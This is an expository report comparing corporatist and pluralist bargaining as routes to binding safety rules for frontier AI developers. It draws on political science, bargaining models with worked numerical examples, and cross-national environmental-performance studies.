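# Corporatist and pluralist bargaining as routes to binding AI safety rules

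## What are corporatist and pluralist bargaining, and what makes a safety rule binding?

Corporatist and pluralist bargaining are two ways in which organised interests, such as employers, trade unions, professions and campaign groups, help make public rules. Under corporatism, the state bargains with a few recognised organisations that represent whole sectors, traditionally employers and unions, and those organisations help carry out the result. Under pluralism, many competing groups try to influence legislators, agencies and courts, and none has a guaranteed seat. Political scientists have compared the two for about fifty years, in fields such as environmental protection, workplace safety and banking. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. They can negotiate safety rules with frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models),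 or let those companies, campaigners, unions and states contest the rules in legislatures and courts.

Negotiation is usually faster than legislation. A company can sign a promise within weeks, while a law may take years and may fail. It is less clear which creates the stronger duty. Courts can enforce a law, whereas a company can abandon a promise, but a law that survives years of lobbying may require very little, and a promise can later become law. Preferring soft arrangements is also not always a way to avoid hard ones. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observed that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, even though precise and legally binding rules have advantages.

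### Two ways of organising interests

Several dictatorships called themselves corporatist in the 1930s, and the word remained pejorative long after most of them had fallen. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, Schmitter (1974) tried to make it usable again by defining it in terms of observable facts about how associations are organised and how they connect to the state, whatever ideology the government professes.

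Schmitter defines corporatism as a system in which a small number of organisations represent interests. Each is the only one of its kind, so an industry has one employers' federation and one union rather than several. Membership is compulsory, by law or in practice. The organisations do not compete, and each has a hierarchy, with local branches answering to a national body. The state recognises or licenses them and grants each "a deliberate representational monopoly" in its field. In exchange, they accept some control over whom they choose as leaders and what they demand. The body at the top is usually called a peak association, which represents most of a sector or class and can commit its members.

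Pluralism is the opposite of corporatism in nearly every respect. Its best-known theorists were the American political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl, and Schmitter complained in 1974 that their paradigm had so far dominated the discipline in North America. He describes a pluralist system as having an unspecified number of voluntary, competing groups that are not ranked in a hierarchy and decide for themselves what they care about. The state does not license, subsidise or control them, and no group has a monopoly on speaking for anyone.

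Schmitter listed the benefits pluralists expected from this: leaders stay accountable because members can go elsewhere, demands stay moderate because people belong to several groups with different aims, new groups can enter easily, and a group that grows too strong provokes others to organise against it. These benefits depend on an assumption he also listed, that political resources are widely dispersed. Where one side holds most of the money and technical knowledge, this balancing may not happen.

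The case against corporatism was that in Brazil and Portugal, the systems Schmitter had studied most closely, it lasted partly because governments co-opted group leaders, deliberately narrowed the circle of people whose views counted, and sometimes used physical repression. Sweden also had a small number of recognised associations that did not compete with one another, but it was plainly a different sort of country. Schmitter therefore distinguished two kinds of corporatism by how the associations gained their monopoly. In state corporatism, the government creates the organisations and keeps them dependent, as in Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Fascist Italy. In societal corporatism, the associations win their position themselves, by merging with rivals or outlasting them, until public officials have to deal with them. The clearest examples were Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and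 Denmark. Austria has had both kinds. Schmitter classed the Dollfuss dictatorship of the 1930s as state corporatism, while postwar democratic Austria became a textbook case of societal corporatism.

For a democracy deciding how to regulate AI, the relevant form of corporatism is the postwar democratic one, also called neocorporatism. Streeck (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, described its groups as more voluntary than those of the dictatorships, with rights to take part in policy and to govern some of their own affairs, provided they accepted the primacy of parliament.

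In Sweden, for example, peak associations of employers and workers made a treaty of "social peace" in the 1930s, and the habit of settling matters between organisations spread in the following decades. *Retrenchment Without Liberalisation* (Bergh and Erlingsson, 2025) describes how Swedish governments prepared a large reform in that period. They appointed a broad commission of inquiry, gave it adequate time, invited interest groups into the negotiations and asked expert agencies for comments before deciding. The associations also had work to do after the decision. Schmitter quoted a description of them as bodies that "deputize for the state in whole sectors of public life".

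Schmitter defined corporatism as a way of organising interests, which is different from bargaining over policy. *What is Corporatism?*, by Cawson, counts Schmitter's sense as one of three main uses of the word. The other two are a new economic system, distinct from capitalism and socialism, and a form of state within capitalism. Much of the later work combines Schmitter's structure with negotiation between the state, employers and unions. In the classic bargain, union confederations hold back wage claims and the government expands their members' welfare benefits. The bargain holds only if a confederation can stop its members from pursuing higher claims anyway, which is why structure and bargaining tend to appear together, though not always.

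Schmitter was cautious about whether the difference between corporatism and pluralism changed what governments did. He saw very strong evidence that the two systems worked differently, "if often to produce generally similar outcomes". Much of the research since then has tested whether he was right about the outcomes.

### How researchers score countries

To test such claims across countries, researchers score how corporatist each country is. Alan Siaroff's 1999 index combined several features, including the share of workers in unions and how centralised wage bargaining was. *Changing of the guard* (Jahn 2016) scored 42 countries for every year from 1960 to 2010. *Corporatism and the Labour Income Share* (Holzner 2018) used Jahn's score to study how much of national income goes to workers, and explained its three components. Structure is how centralised and hierarchical the organisations are,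 function is how closely they act in concert with the state, and scope is how much of society their agreements cover. On Holzner's charts, the scores run from roughly −2 to 2.

Austria and Sweden are the traditional corporatist countries on such scales, and the United States and Britain are at the pluralist end. Schmitter had already named those two, along with France and Ireland, as consistently resistant to corporatism, but he reported that other scholars had noticed corporatist features emerging in parts of the system even there. A national score is an average, so a single industry can differ greatly from it.

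Countries also become more or less corporatist over time. Jahn found no general decline over the five decades, but the model corporatist states, especially Sweden, cut back their arrangements. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg extended theirs, and Slovenia and South Africa joined the group. Bergh and Erlingsson list the decline of corporatism and the rise of lobbying among seven tentative explanations for Sweden's drift away from consensual policy-making after 2000. A study that applies a single "corporatist" label to forty years of Swedish history therefore treats two rather different systems as one. *Quantitative indicators of corporatism*, a survey of 42 measures of corporatism, found little justification for scores that never change over time.

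A further problem, which matters more for AI, is that these indices cover industrial relations and economic policy, especially wage bargaining. A country that settles pay centrally may well settle chemical limits or machine guards the same way, but its score does not show that it does. Using the score to explain safety rules assumes that a country's way of bargaining carries over from one field to another.

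### When only two sides are at the table

Suppose that a president and six AI companies sign an agreement on testing models before release. This resembles corporatist bargaining, since the state negotiates with a few powerful organisations and expects them to carry out what they agree. But it lacks two features of corporatism. First, no union or public-interest body takes part, so only the government has a standing reason to ask for more than the companies want to give. Second, no association answers for its members. Each company signs for itself, none can discipline another, and a seventh developer that didn't sign isn't bound by the agreement.

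In this report, a state–industry bargain is an agreement between a government and companies, negotiated without a union or other counterweight. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is an example.

The distinction between corporatism and a state–industry bargain determines which evidence is relevant. If corporatist countries turn out to have cleaner air or safer factories, the reason may be that unions or other organised groups pushed for it, or that peak associations could make their members comply. A state–industry bargain has neither mechanism, so its supporters cannot simply cite Austria's results as evidence for it. Likewise, a voluntary deal between a government and an industry that achieves nothing is poor evidence against a system in which unions took part and associations could bind their members.

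A missing counterweight also raises the risk of capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies, or the largest of them, instead of the public. Something outside the negotiations might partly replace the counterweight, most obviously legislative threat, which is the chance, as companies see it, that legislators will impose a law if the parties reach no agreement.

### Five tests of binding strength

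"Binding", like "corporatist", needs careful definition, and the most useful starting point comes from the study of treaties. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) describe the legal character of an agreement along three dimensions: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (whether the rule defines unambiguously what they must do) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

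Five tests work better for rules on companies: legal force, precision, coverage, outside checking and penalty. Legal force and precision correspond to the first two of those dimensions, and outside checking to most of delegation. Coverage and penalty are additions. Abbott and colleagues deliberately moved away from the idea that law requires a sovereign who can coerce, because almost no international institution would qualify. But a national government can fine a company on its own soil and decide whom a rule covers.

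Legal force ranges from an unconditional duty to a text that expressly denies any intention to be bound. Most of the interesting cases fall in between. Abbott and colleagues collected ways that drafters soften formally binding treaties. The 1994 climate convention requires states to limit emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities. Under the International Monetary Fund's articles, members are to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Any of these devices could be used in a document about AI.

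A precise rule leaves less room for reasonable disagreement about what it means. A speed limit, for example, is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Vague rules can still constrain behavior if courts interpret them. The standard example is the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts and agencies have spent more than a century working out what that covers. In international affairs, however, Abbott and colleagues note that the actors an imprecise norm is supposed to govern are mostly the ones who interpret it. An AI company likewise mostly interprets its own voluntary pledges, so precision matters most where outside checking is weakest.

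Outside checking means that someone other than the company can find out what it did and rule on it. Abbott and colleagues rank ways of settling disputes in ascending order, from pure political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts that private parties can approach directly. They rank ways of carrying rules out from confidential monitoring and recommendations to binding regulations with central enforcement. A text can be strong in other respects and still provide little outside checking. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts substances that destroy the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegated very little authority to apply its rules.

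Coverage is the share of frontier developers, and of their activity, that a rule reaches. A rule about public release, for instance, doesn't cover models that a company uses only in-house. Compulsory membership left few firms outside corporatist systems, but a voluntary agreement has no way to cover firms that don't sign it.

The penalty is what a developer loses if caught breaking a rule, so its effect depends on checking. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a developer $2 million and the fine is $10 million. If inspectors catch one breach in twenty, the expected fine is $500,000 and breaking the rule pays. If they catch one in four, the expected fine under the same rule rises to $2.5 million and breaking it no longer pays.

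The five do not combine easily into a single score. Abbott and colleagues tried something similar, ranking eight combinations of their three dimensions with obligation weighted most heavily, then delegation, then precision. They warned that the order was only indicative. It is fairly clear at the top but less so lower down, and there is no general answer to whether a binding but vague duty outranks a precise promise that an outside body monitors.

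Rankings can also shift over time. The ozone rules began in 1985 with a convention that was binding but consisted mostly of exhortation, and a detailed protocol followed two years later. Defenders of voluntary AI commitments hope those commitments will develop the same way. But rules do not always become more legalized. The same article cites whaling, where legalization stayed roughly constant, and exchange rates, where it seems to have declined as governments moved from fixed to floating rates.

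### Strict rules and firm rules

None of the five tests measures a rule's stringency, which is how much safety it demands, as distinct from how firmly it binds. Abbott and colleagues made the same distinction for treaties, pointing out that a declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same content as a binding treaty. Two versions of an invented rule about biological weapons show how much stringency and binding force can differ.

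| | Version A: a signed letter | Version B: a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Never release a model that could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen | Before release, put ten set questions about pathogens to the model and file the answers; release may go ahead whatever they are |
| Legal force | None | Full |
| Precision | Low: "could help" has no definition | High |
| Coverage | Companies that sign | Every developer above a set training cost |
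| Outside checking | None | A regulator receives the file and can inspect the records |
| Penalty | Embarrassment | $1 million for each day of delay in filing |
| Stringency | Very high | Close to nil |

Version A is strict but unenforceable, while Version B is enforceable but requires so little that a company could comply perfectly and still release a model that explains how to culture anthrax. A campaigner would be misled by only counting statutes, which favors B, or by only considering how ambitious the rules are, which favors A. Strictness and enforceability may also be hard to secure together in a negotiation, because a company gives up less by accepting an enforceable rule that requires little or a strict rule that nobody can enforce.

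The strength of a text, compliance with it and the final outcome also need to be kept separate. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition, because if "legalized" already meant "obeyed", nobody could ask whether legal form makes people obey. They use an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer to show that a vague rule can have more effect than a precise one. Drivers on a certain road normally do 50 miles an hour. A precise limit of 55 gets full compliance and changes nothing, while a vague sign saying "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if that is how they understand "slowly".

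The example shows why compliance rates in particular can mislead. An industry that helps to choose its own target may choose 55 and then report that every member met it. Outcomes can also mislead, since pollution can fall because a recession closed factories. In research on the two systems, comparisons of national environmental records mostly look at outcomes, studies of negotiated agreements often count whether industry met its targets, and comparisons of safety law may begin with the wording of the standards. A finding about one of these measures needs further argument before it can support a conclusion about another.

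For AI rules, outcomes are the weakest of the three measures. The disasters that the strictest rules aim to prevent would be rare even without rules, so several years without one would be little evidence of whether a rule had worked. AI rules therefore have to be judged mainly by what their texts require and whether anyone can check that companies comply.

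## How does each kind of bargaining make rules strict or weak?

A company that negotiates over a safety rule compares the proposed rule with what it expects to happen if the talks fail. It has little reason to accept anything expensive if no law is in prospect, but if a strict law is nearly certain, it may accept a strict agreement to avoid something worse. The government makes the same comparison. In the 1990s economists turned these comparisons into a simple model, mostly to explain why polluters signed agreements that no statute required. The model has only two parties, so it best fits a bargain between the state and an industry. Corporatism and pluralism change who negotiates and who can make a law more or less likely.

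### Bargaining under a threat

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, set out a version with one company, one regulator and a legislature that may act if the other two do not agree. Their article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) became a starting point for much of the later work. Write p for the chance that the legislature passes a statute if the talks fail. The company accepts an agreement if

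cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the statute

and the regulator accepts it if

net benefit of the agreement ≥ p × net benefit of the statute

where net benefit means the value of the extra safety to the public minus what it costs the company.

Suppose the statute would require 10 units of safety, where a unit might be a fixed number of hours of testing. Under the statute, *a* units cost the company *a*², so 10 units cost 100. Under an agreement the company chooses its own methods, and the same *a* units cost only 0.8*a*². Each unit is worth 20 to the public, so the statute's net benefit is 200 − 100 = 100. (Ten units is also the best the legislature could choose, since an eleventh would cost 21.)

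If p is 0.5, a company that refuses to sign expects to pay 50, so it will accept any agreement for which 0.8*a*² is at most 50, or up to about 7.9 units. The regulator expects a net benefit of 50 from legislation, so it needs 20*a* − 0.8*a*² to be at least 50, which requires at least 2.8 units. Any deal between 2.8 and 7.9 units leaves both sides better off than waiting for the vote.

| Chance of the statute | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts | Deal between equals | Expected from legislation |
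|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 9 |

When a law is more likely, the whole range of agreements that both sides would accept becomes stricter. Segerson and Miceli found the same in general. With a single company, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and a higher chance of legislation usually makes it stricter.

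A regulator would settle for 2.8 units, even though legislation would produce 5 on average, because it counts the company's costs as well as the public's safety, and 2.8 units cost very little. A regulator who cared only about safety would refuse anything below 5. This is why people often disagree about such deals. A campaigner can correctly complain that a 4-unit agreement delivers less safety than the legislature probably would have, while an economist can correctly reply that the agreement has the higher net benefit (67 against 50).

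Most of the room for a deal comes from certainty rather than flexibility. Even if the agreement cost as much per unit as the statute, the range at p = 0.5 would still run from 2.9 to 7.1. Each further unit of safety costs more than the last, so the company would rather do 5 units for sure than gamble on doing either 10 or none. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, show that this holds whenever costs rise this way, and that the regulator also gains from settling because it avoids the effort of getting a bill passed.

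The two conditions set the range of possible agreements, and bargaining power determines where in that range the deal falls. Bargaining power depends on which side can wait longer, which would lose more from a breakdown, and which understands the technology better. *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy* finds that the state gains from being patient and from having low bargaining costs. The "deal between equals" in the table uses the standard Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. This deal yields much more safety than expected legislation when the law is unlikely to pass (2.2 units against 1) and slightly less when it is nearly certain to pass (8.1 against 9). A government that cares mainly about how much safety it gets should therefore be most willing to negotiate when it would probably lose the vote, and should usually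 legislate when it has a near-certain majority.

### How companies lower the threat

So far p, the chance of a law, has been fixed, but companies can lower it by lobbying legislators before the talks begin. If they lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, the range falls from 2.8–7.9 to 1.6–6.1, and the deal between equals falls from 5.4 units to 4.0. The company's cost under that deal drops from about 23 to 13, so up to 10 spent on lobbying would pay for itself, even if the legislature never votes. The only visible result is a weaker agreement, which makes the lobbying's influence hard for outsiders to detect.

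Lobbying that would take place only after the talks fail has a different effect. If it is expensive, the prospect of it makes an agreement more attractive to both sides but makes the agreement's content harder to predict. Fleckinger and Glachant also analyse a contest in which the chance of a law, p, depends on how much each side spends on winning the vote. Suppose each side has 100 at stake. Both then spend 25, and p is 0.5. The company expects to lose 75 if it refuses an agreement, so it will accept up to 9.7 units to avoid the fight. The regulator expects to gain only 25 from the fight, so it will settle for as little as 1.3 units.

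A company can also forestall legislation, which means making a voluntary promise before anyone asks, in order to make legislation less likely. If the company in the example does 3 units voluntarily, the public already has a net benefit of about 53, and the statute would add only 47 instead of 100. A regulator with less to gain will put less work into the bill, so p falls. Fleckinger and Glachant find that this harms the public if the regulator then negotiates an agreement, because the company's early action has weakened the threat behind the talks. If the regulator can only legislate, the public gains, because it keeps the 3 units even when the bill fails.

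They conclude that a regulator with little bargaining power would serve the public better if the constitution forbade it to make agreements. This result depends on the assumption that the regulator's effort changes a law's chance of passing. When they assumed instead that effort changes the law's content, self-regulation made no difference to the public's welfare.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) studied how companies can forestall a law by making the public less likely to campaign for it. In their model, people must pay to become informed and organised before they can press for a law. Suppose a campaign would cost 30 to organise and win rules worth 50 to the public. If companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than 20, the remaining gains are worth less than the 30 needed to organise the campaign.

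When organising a campaign is very expensive, companies don't have to offer any self-regulation, because nobody will campaign. As the cost falls, they must offer more. If it falls far enough, they may stop offering any, because preventing the campaign would cost more than fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn against large subsidies for consumer advocates, which could replace cheap self-regulation with costly political conflict.

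They also find that, under certain conditions, forestalling benefits both sides, since the public could have campaigned and chose not to. But they assume that companies cannot undo their voluntary measures, for instance because the measures are built into a factory. That is reasonable for a new filter, but a company can rewrite a published safety policy once the campaigners have stopped.

Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law did not limit. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, after Congress required companies to report them. As the theory predicts, releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. Maxwell and colleagues corrected for the possibility that environmentalists choose to live in clean states. But membership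 is an indirect measure of legislative threat, and companies in those states may also have feared for their reputations. There are also no figures from before 1987 to show how quickly releases were already falling.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

In the basic model, the company does what it signed. In most real agreements of this kind, the regulator cannot legally enforce the agreement and can only ask the legislature for the law it had given up. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, shows that the company then complies only if compliance costs less than the later law, whose cost is discounted because it lies in the future.

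In the example with p at 0.5, refusing costs the company an expected 50. If the company gives a cost two or three years away half the weight of the same cost today, the future law counts as only 25, and the company will keep an agreement only up to 5.6 units. It will still sign for more, because signing delays the law. Signing a 9-unit agreement and breaking it costs 25, whereas refusing to sign costs 50. A company's willingness to sign an ambitious but unenforceable agreement is therefore weak evidence that it intends to comply.

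The threat can also shrink after the deal is signed. Legislators move on to other subjects, the minister who drafted the bill leaves, and p may fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Even a fairly patient company, which discounts the future by only a fifth, would then honor a deal of no more than about 4.5 units, so it would break the 5.4-unit deal that equals would have struck. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Héritier and Sandra Eckert, describes this sequence in European recycling. The threat of a law made industry willing to regulate itself, but once self-regulation had forestalled the law, the government had little control over how companies carried out their promises.

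Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007) finds that unenforceable agreements can work better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Effective lobbying weakens the law that would otherwise pass, so an agreement can more easily improve on it, and a patient company takes even a distant penalty seriously. But lobbying also weakens the penalty, because the company would face that same weak law if it broke the agreement.

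Governments also break agreements. A company signs partly to avoid a law, so it gains less if the law may come anyway. With p at 0.5 and a 20% chance that the legislature acts despite the agreement, the most the company will accept falls from 7.9 units to 6.8. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), which compares the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, argues mainly that firms hold back when later rule changes could destroy the benefit of their efforts. Ideally, a government could easily pass a law if the talks failed and would be unable to pass one if they succeeded, but few constitutions provide for this.

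### The corporatist mechanism

Most industries contain several companies, and each would like the others to make the effort. If ten companies identical to the one in the example, with p at 0.5, all join an agreement that requires 54 units in total, each does 5.4 units and pays about 23. If three stay out, the other seven must each do 7.7 units and pay about 48. They will still do it, because they expect to pay 50 if the agreement collapses. If a fourth stayed out, the remaining six would have to pay 65 each, so they would let the agreement collapse.

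So the agreement survives with three companies paying nothing, and every company hopes to be one of the three. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that under the threat of a tax, a sub-group of firms takes part even though the others free-ride. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that in bargaining with several firms at once, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

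Corporatism offers a solution, because a peak association can commit its members. In 1985 Wolfgang Streeck and Philippe Schmitter called this arrangement "private interest government". The state gives an association public duties, such as setting standards and inspecting members, and the association can expel cheats or deny them services they need. The association often knows the trade better than government inspectors do, and companies may accept discipline from it that they would resist from an official. In the example, the seven volunteers have good reason to want an association that could bind all ten companies, because it would cut each volunteer's bill from 48 to 23.

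But an association that controls its members well could use that power to resist regulation. The American economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why some might not in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He distinguished narrow interest groups from encompassing ones, whose members make up a large part of society. Suppose a policy brings an association's members 10 million dollars and costs the country 100 million. A trade association whose members earn 1% of national income bears 1 million of the cost, so it supports the policy. A federation whose members earn half of national income bears 50 million, so it opposes the policy out of self-interest.

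This argument covers only harms to the members of employers' federations and unions, who are producers. A union and an employer may agree readily on guards for dangerous machines, since the machines injure the union's members. They may agree just as readily to send smoke over the next town if cleaning it up would eliminate jobs. Even the broadest national federation does not represent foreigners or future generations, so the argument does not cover harms to them.

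A union that takes part in the bargaining can also change the deal directly. Suppose the union's members bear the risk and do not count the company's costs, so they reject anything below the 5 units they could expect from legislation. If the union has a veto, the range of possible deals at p = 0.5 shrinks from 2.8–7.9 to 5–7.9, which rules out the weak deals that a regulator alone might have accepted. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect stricter rules from corporatism than from a state–industry bargain, but it holds only if the union cares more about safety than about protecting jobs.

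Even a complete set of organisations may need the threat of state legislation to reach agreement. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that negotiations work differently when the state could decide the matter alone, and he called this legislative threat the shadow of hierarchy. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, by Héritier and Lehmkuhl, collects European cases that mostly support him. One is the European social dialogue, in which unions and employers negotiate labour rules that the European Union can make binding. Both sides took part, as corporatism requires, but the dialogue depended strongly on the threat of legislation and tended to end in stalemate without it.

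The same collection shows that governments can weaken their own threats to legislate. In talks with the plastics and paper industries, the European Commission's environment department preferred legislation and its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, which made the threat of a law less credible. Self-regulation then worked poorly in plastics and better in paper. But strong market incentives pushed paper companies in the same direction, so the success there is little evidence of how well bargaining works.

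A credible threat may not be enough either. Meyer describes an attempt at self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves the same container by ship, rail and road. The industry believed the Commission's threat, and public bodies had fairly strong control over the process, yet the attempt failed. The basic model does not account for this case, because it assumes that companies that want an agreement can produce one.

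### The pluralist mechanism

Under pluralism, the content of a rule depends on the balance of pressure between competing groups. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its best-known mathematical form in 1983. He concluded, fairly hopefully, that very wasteful policies should attract more opposition than support, because they cost the losers much more than they bring the winners and so give the losers a strong reason to fight. For example, a company that saves $1 million by imposing $50 million in damage should meet fierce resistance.

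The people a safety rule would protect may not get a strict one, because they have to organise first. Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost ten companies 10 million dollars each and would be worth 20 dollars to each of 10 million people. The public would gain 200 million dollars and the companies would lose 100 million, so the rule is worth having. Each company will hire lobbyists to save its 10 million, but hardly anyone will give up a Saturday to campaign for 20 dollars, because they would get the benefit anyway.

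Maxwell and colleagues analyze this using Becker's framework. Each person or company spends on lobbying only until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, ignoring the benefit to allies, so the larger group falls further short of its potential strength. They conclude that where consumers outnumber companies, open political competition produces some regulation, but less than would be best for society. On this account, the backlash that pluralists relied on to check strong groups comes only after a very large provocation.

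In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler set out the economic theory of capture, which holds that industries often want regulation and obtain rules designed mainly for their own benefit, such as licences that keep out competitors. Regulated companies care about their regulator's decisions every day, have the information it needs, and often have the jobs its staff would like next. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also need votes from the people who pay for such favours, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants.

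Capture can produce strict rules as well as lenient ones. A large company may support a mandatory audit costing 5 million dollars a year because a smaller rival cannot afford it. The rule may be useful, but the large company supports it to protect its market share. De Bettignies and Robinson describe another possibility, in which firms lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from looking like good citizens by behaving better than those rules require.

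Capture can weaken corporatist bargaining too. Suppose the state's negotiators come to see safety as the industry does, and value each unit at 10 instead of 20. To them the statute has no net benefit (100 of safety at a cost of 100), so they will accept any agreement that does some good, however likely the law is. With p at 0.5, the deal between equals falls from 5.4 units to 3.7. People outside the negotiations may never find out, whereas opponents in a legislature can read the bill. Hansen (1997) concluded that agreements can leave society worse off, and that an effective legislative veto over them reduces this danger but does not remove it.

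Defenders of pluralism reply that the imbalance between companies and the public is not permanent. A scandal makes the public much easier to organise. After a fatal accident, millions of people learn of the same risk on the same day without anyone paying to inform them. Mandatory disclosure can have a similar but weaker effect. Maxwell and colleagues cite research on the first publication of American toxic-release figures, which found that the firms whose share prices fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

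Courts also help, because a single injured person with a large claim can sue without first organizing a movement, and the court can force a company to hand over documents that no campaigner could have obtained. Elections give ambitious politicians a reason to take up the cause of people who have never joined any group, since those people can still vote.

All three remedies are limited in how well they prevent harm. Scandals and lawsuits usually come only after someone has been harmed, and public anger fades within months while the industry's lobbyists stay. But a statute passed in those months remains in force until someone assembles a majority to repeal it. The obstacles that make laws hard to pass also make them hard to repeal, a protection that a promise made during the same scandal lacks.

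### What the evidence should show

If the threat model is right, negotiated rules would be strict where companies expected a law and weak where they did not. Companies facing no threat would promise only what they would have done anyway for profit. The test of an agreement is therefore whether companies did more than they would have done without it, not whether they met their targets. Effort would also fade after signing unless the government could still credibly threaten a law. One case to check this against is the promise European, Japanese and Korean carmakers made to the European Commission to reduce emissions from new cars.

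Corporatist countries should do better where associations are broad and can discipline their members. Olson's argument implies that their advantage should be largest when the members themselves are in danger, so it should be larger for workplace safety than for pollution. If corporatist countries also have cleaner air, the members' own interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A country's results should also get worse if its peak associations lose members or authority, even if the formal committees continue to meet. How far AI could meet these conditions depends on who could speak for its developers and for the people at risk.

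Pluralist systems should be more erratic, producing little for long periods and then passing strict laws soon after disasters. These laws should protect well-organised victims better than scattered ones. Pluralist rules should score well on legal force and penalty even when they demand little, because the rules that get through the competition between interest groups are statutes. State–industry bargains should tend to settle near the weak end of the possible range when nobody in the negotiations or the legislature is pressing for more.

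Comparing the results of agreements and laws does not show which works better, because governments do not choose between them at random. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that officials may use voluntary programmes when political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. Such programmes would look weak beside laws passed elsewhere even if they were the best that could be obtained. A fair comparison would set an agreement's results against those of the law that the same legislature would probably have passed, multiplied by that law's chance of passing.

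## Do corporatist countries have better environmental records?

Political scientists can't test this question by experiment, so they compare countries. They score how corporatist each country is, measure its pollution, and check whether the two are correlated after controlling for wealth and other differences. The best-known early studies found that corporatist countries did better. Later studies, using longer records and different methods, have found much less consistent results, and some point to other causes.

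### The evidence in favour

Scruggs (1999), in *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies*, used multiple regression to compare seventeen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over roughly 1970 to 1990. Corporatist countries had much better environmental results than pluralist ones, even after he controlled for income and for how much each economy relied on manufacturing. Whether a country had a consensual form of democracy, in which parties usually have to share power, explained little. The advantage seemed to come from how interest groups were organised rather than from a general habit of compromise.

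Two years later, *Is There Really a Link Between Neo-Corporatism and Environmental Performance?* (Scruggs 2001) found the advantage again, using data for 1980 to 1995 and some extra controls, and called it robust.

The fullest version of the argument is in the book *Sustaining Abundance* (Scruggs 2003), which combines six measures of environmental performance: emissions of sulphur dioxide and of nitrogen oxides, municipal waste, fertiliser use, glass recycling, and the share of the population with wastewater treatment. Where data allowed, Scruggs measured the change from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, so countries scored well for improving, not for having started with few factories. Countries that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, which makes it less likely that the top performers simply started with something easy to fix, such as very wasteful power stations. Because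 most corporatism scores describe wage bargaining, Scruggs also compared countries on a separate measure of corporatism in environmental policy.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different data. Markus Crepaz reported in 1995 that corporatist countries had done better on air pollution, and Detlef Jahn found in 1998 that they also did better on a broader index covering 18 countries. In *The Three Worlds of Environmental Politics* (2013), Jahn compared his own ranking with those of Scruggs and Edeltraud Roller, whose 2005 study covered 21 countries.

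| Ranking | What it counts | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahn, 1998 | Levels of pollution and changes in it | Netherlands, West Germany, Austria, Sweden | United States, Italy, Canada, Ireland |
| Scruggs, 2003 | Changes only | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Austria | Ireland, Spain, Canada, United States |
| Roller, 2005 | Levels only | Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, Portugal | United States, Canada, Australia, Belgium |

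Sweden and Austria, the standard examples of corporatism, are near the top of all three lists, and the United States and Canada are near the bottom of all three. The rankings of several other countries depend heavily on the measure used. Portugal does well on Roller's list, probably because, as Jahn points out, she counted only pollution levels. A country with little industry pollutes little, even if its policies are weak. Belgium, which has strong unions and employers' federations, is near the bottom of Roller's list.

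### Does the explanation fit the pattern?

The usual explanation is that an association able to commit its whole industry stops companies from free-riding. Regular talks between the same officials, engineers and union representatives may also spread knowledge of what works and what it costs, so the government depends less on any one company's estimate. According to the summary in Jordán's *Varieties of capitalism and environmental performance* (2025), Scruggs suggested that firms and unions are also more willing to comply with a policy they helped design from the start. But he recognised that the same organisations could do harm, because interests that favour economic growth may be stronger and better organised in corporatist countries.

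If industry-wide agreements were the main cause, the advantage should be largest for pollution from well-organised industries, such as sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters. It should be small for glass recycling, which depends largely on households, and for wastewater treatment, which public authorities usually provide. But Scruggs found that the leading countries tended to lead on all six measures. This consistency is good evidence against chance, and also against an explanation based only on agreements among companies. Competent local government, or voters willing to pay for public services, could produce the same pattern.

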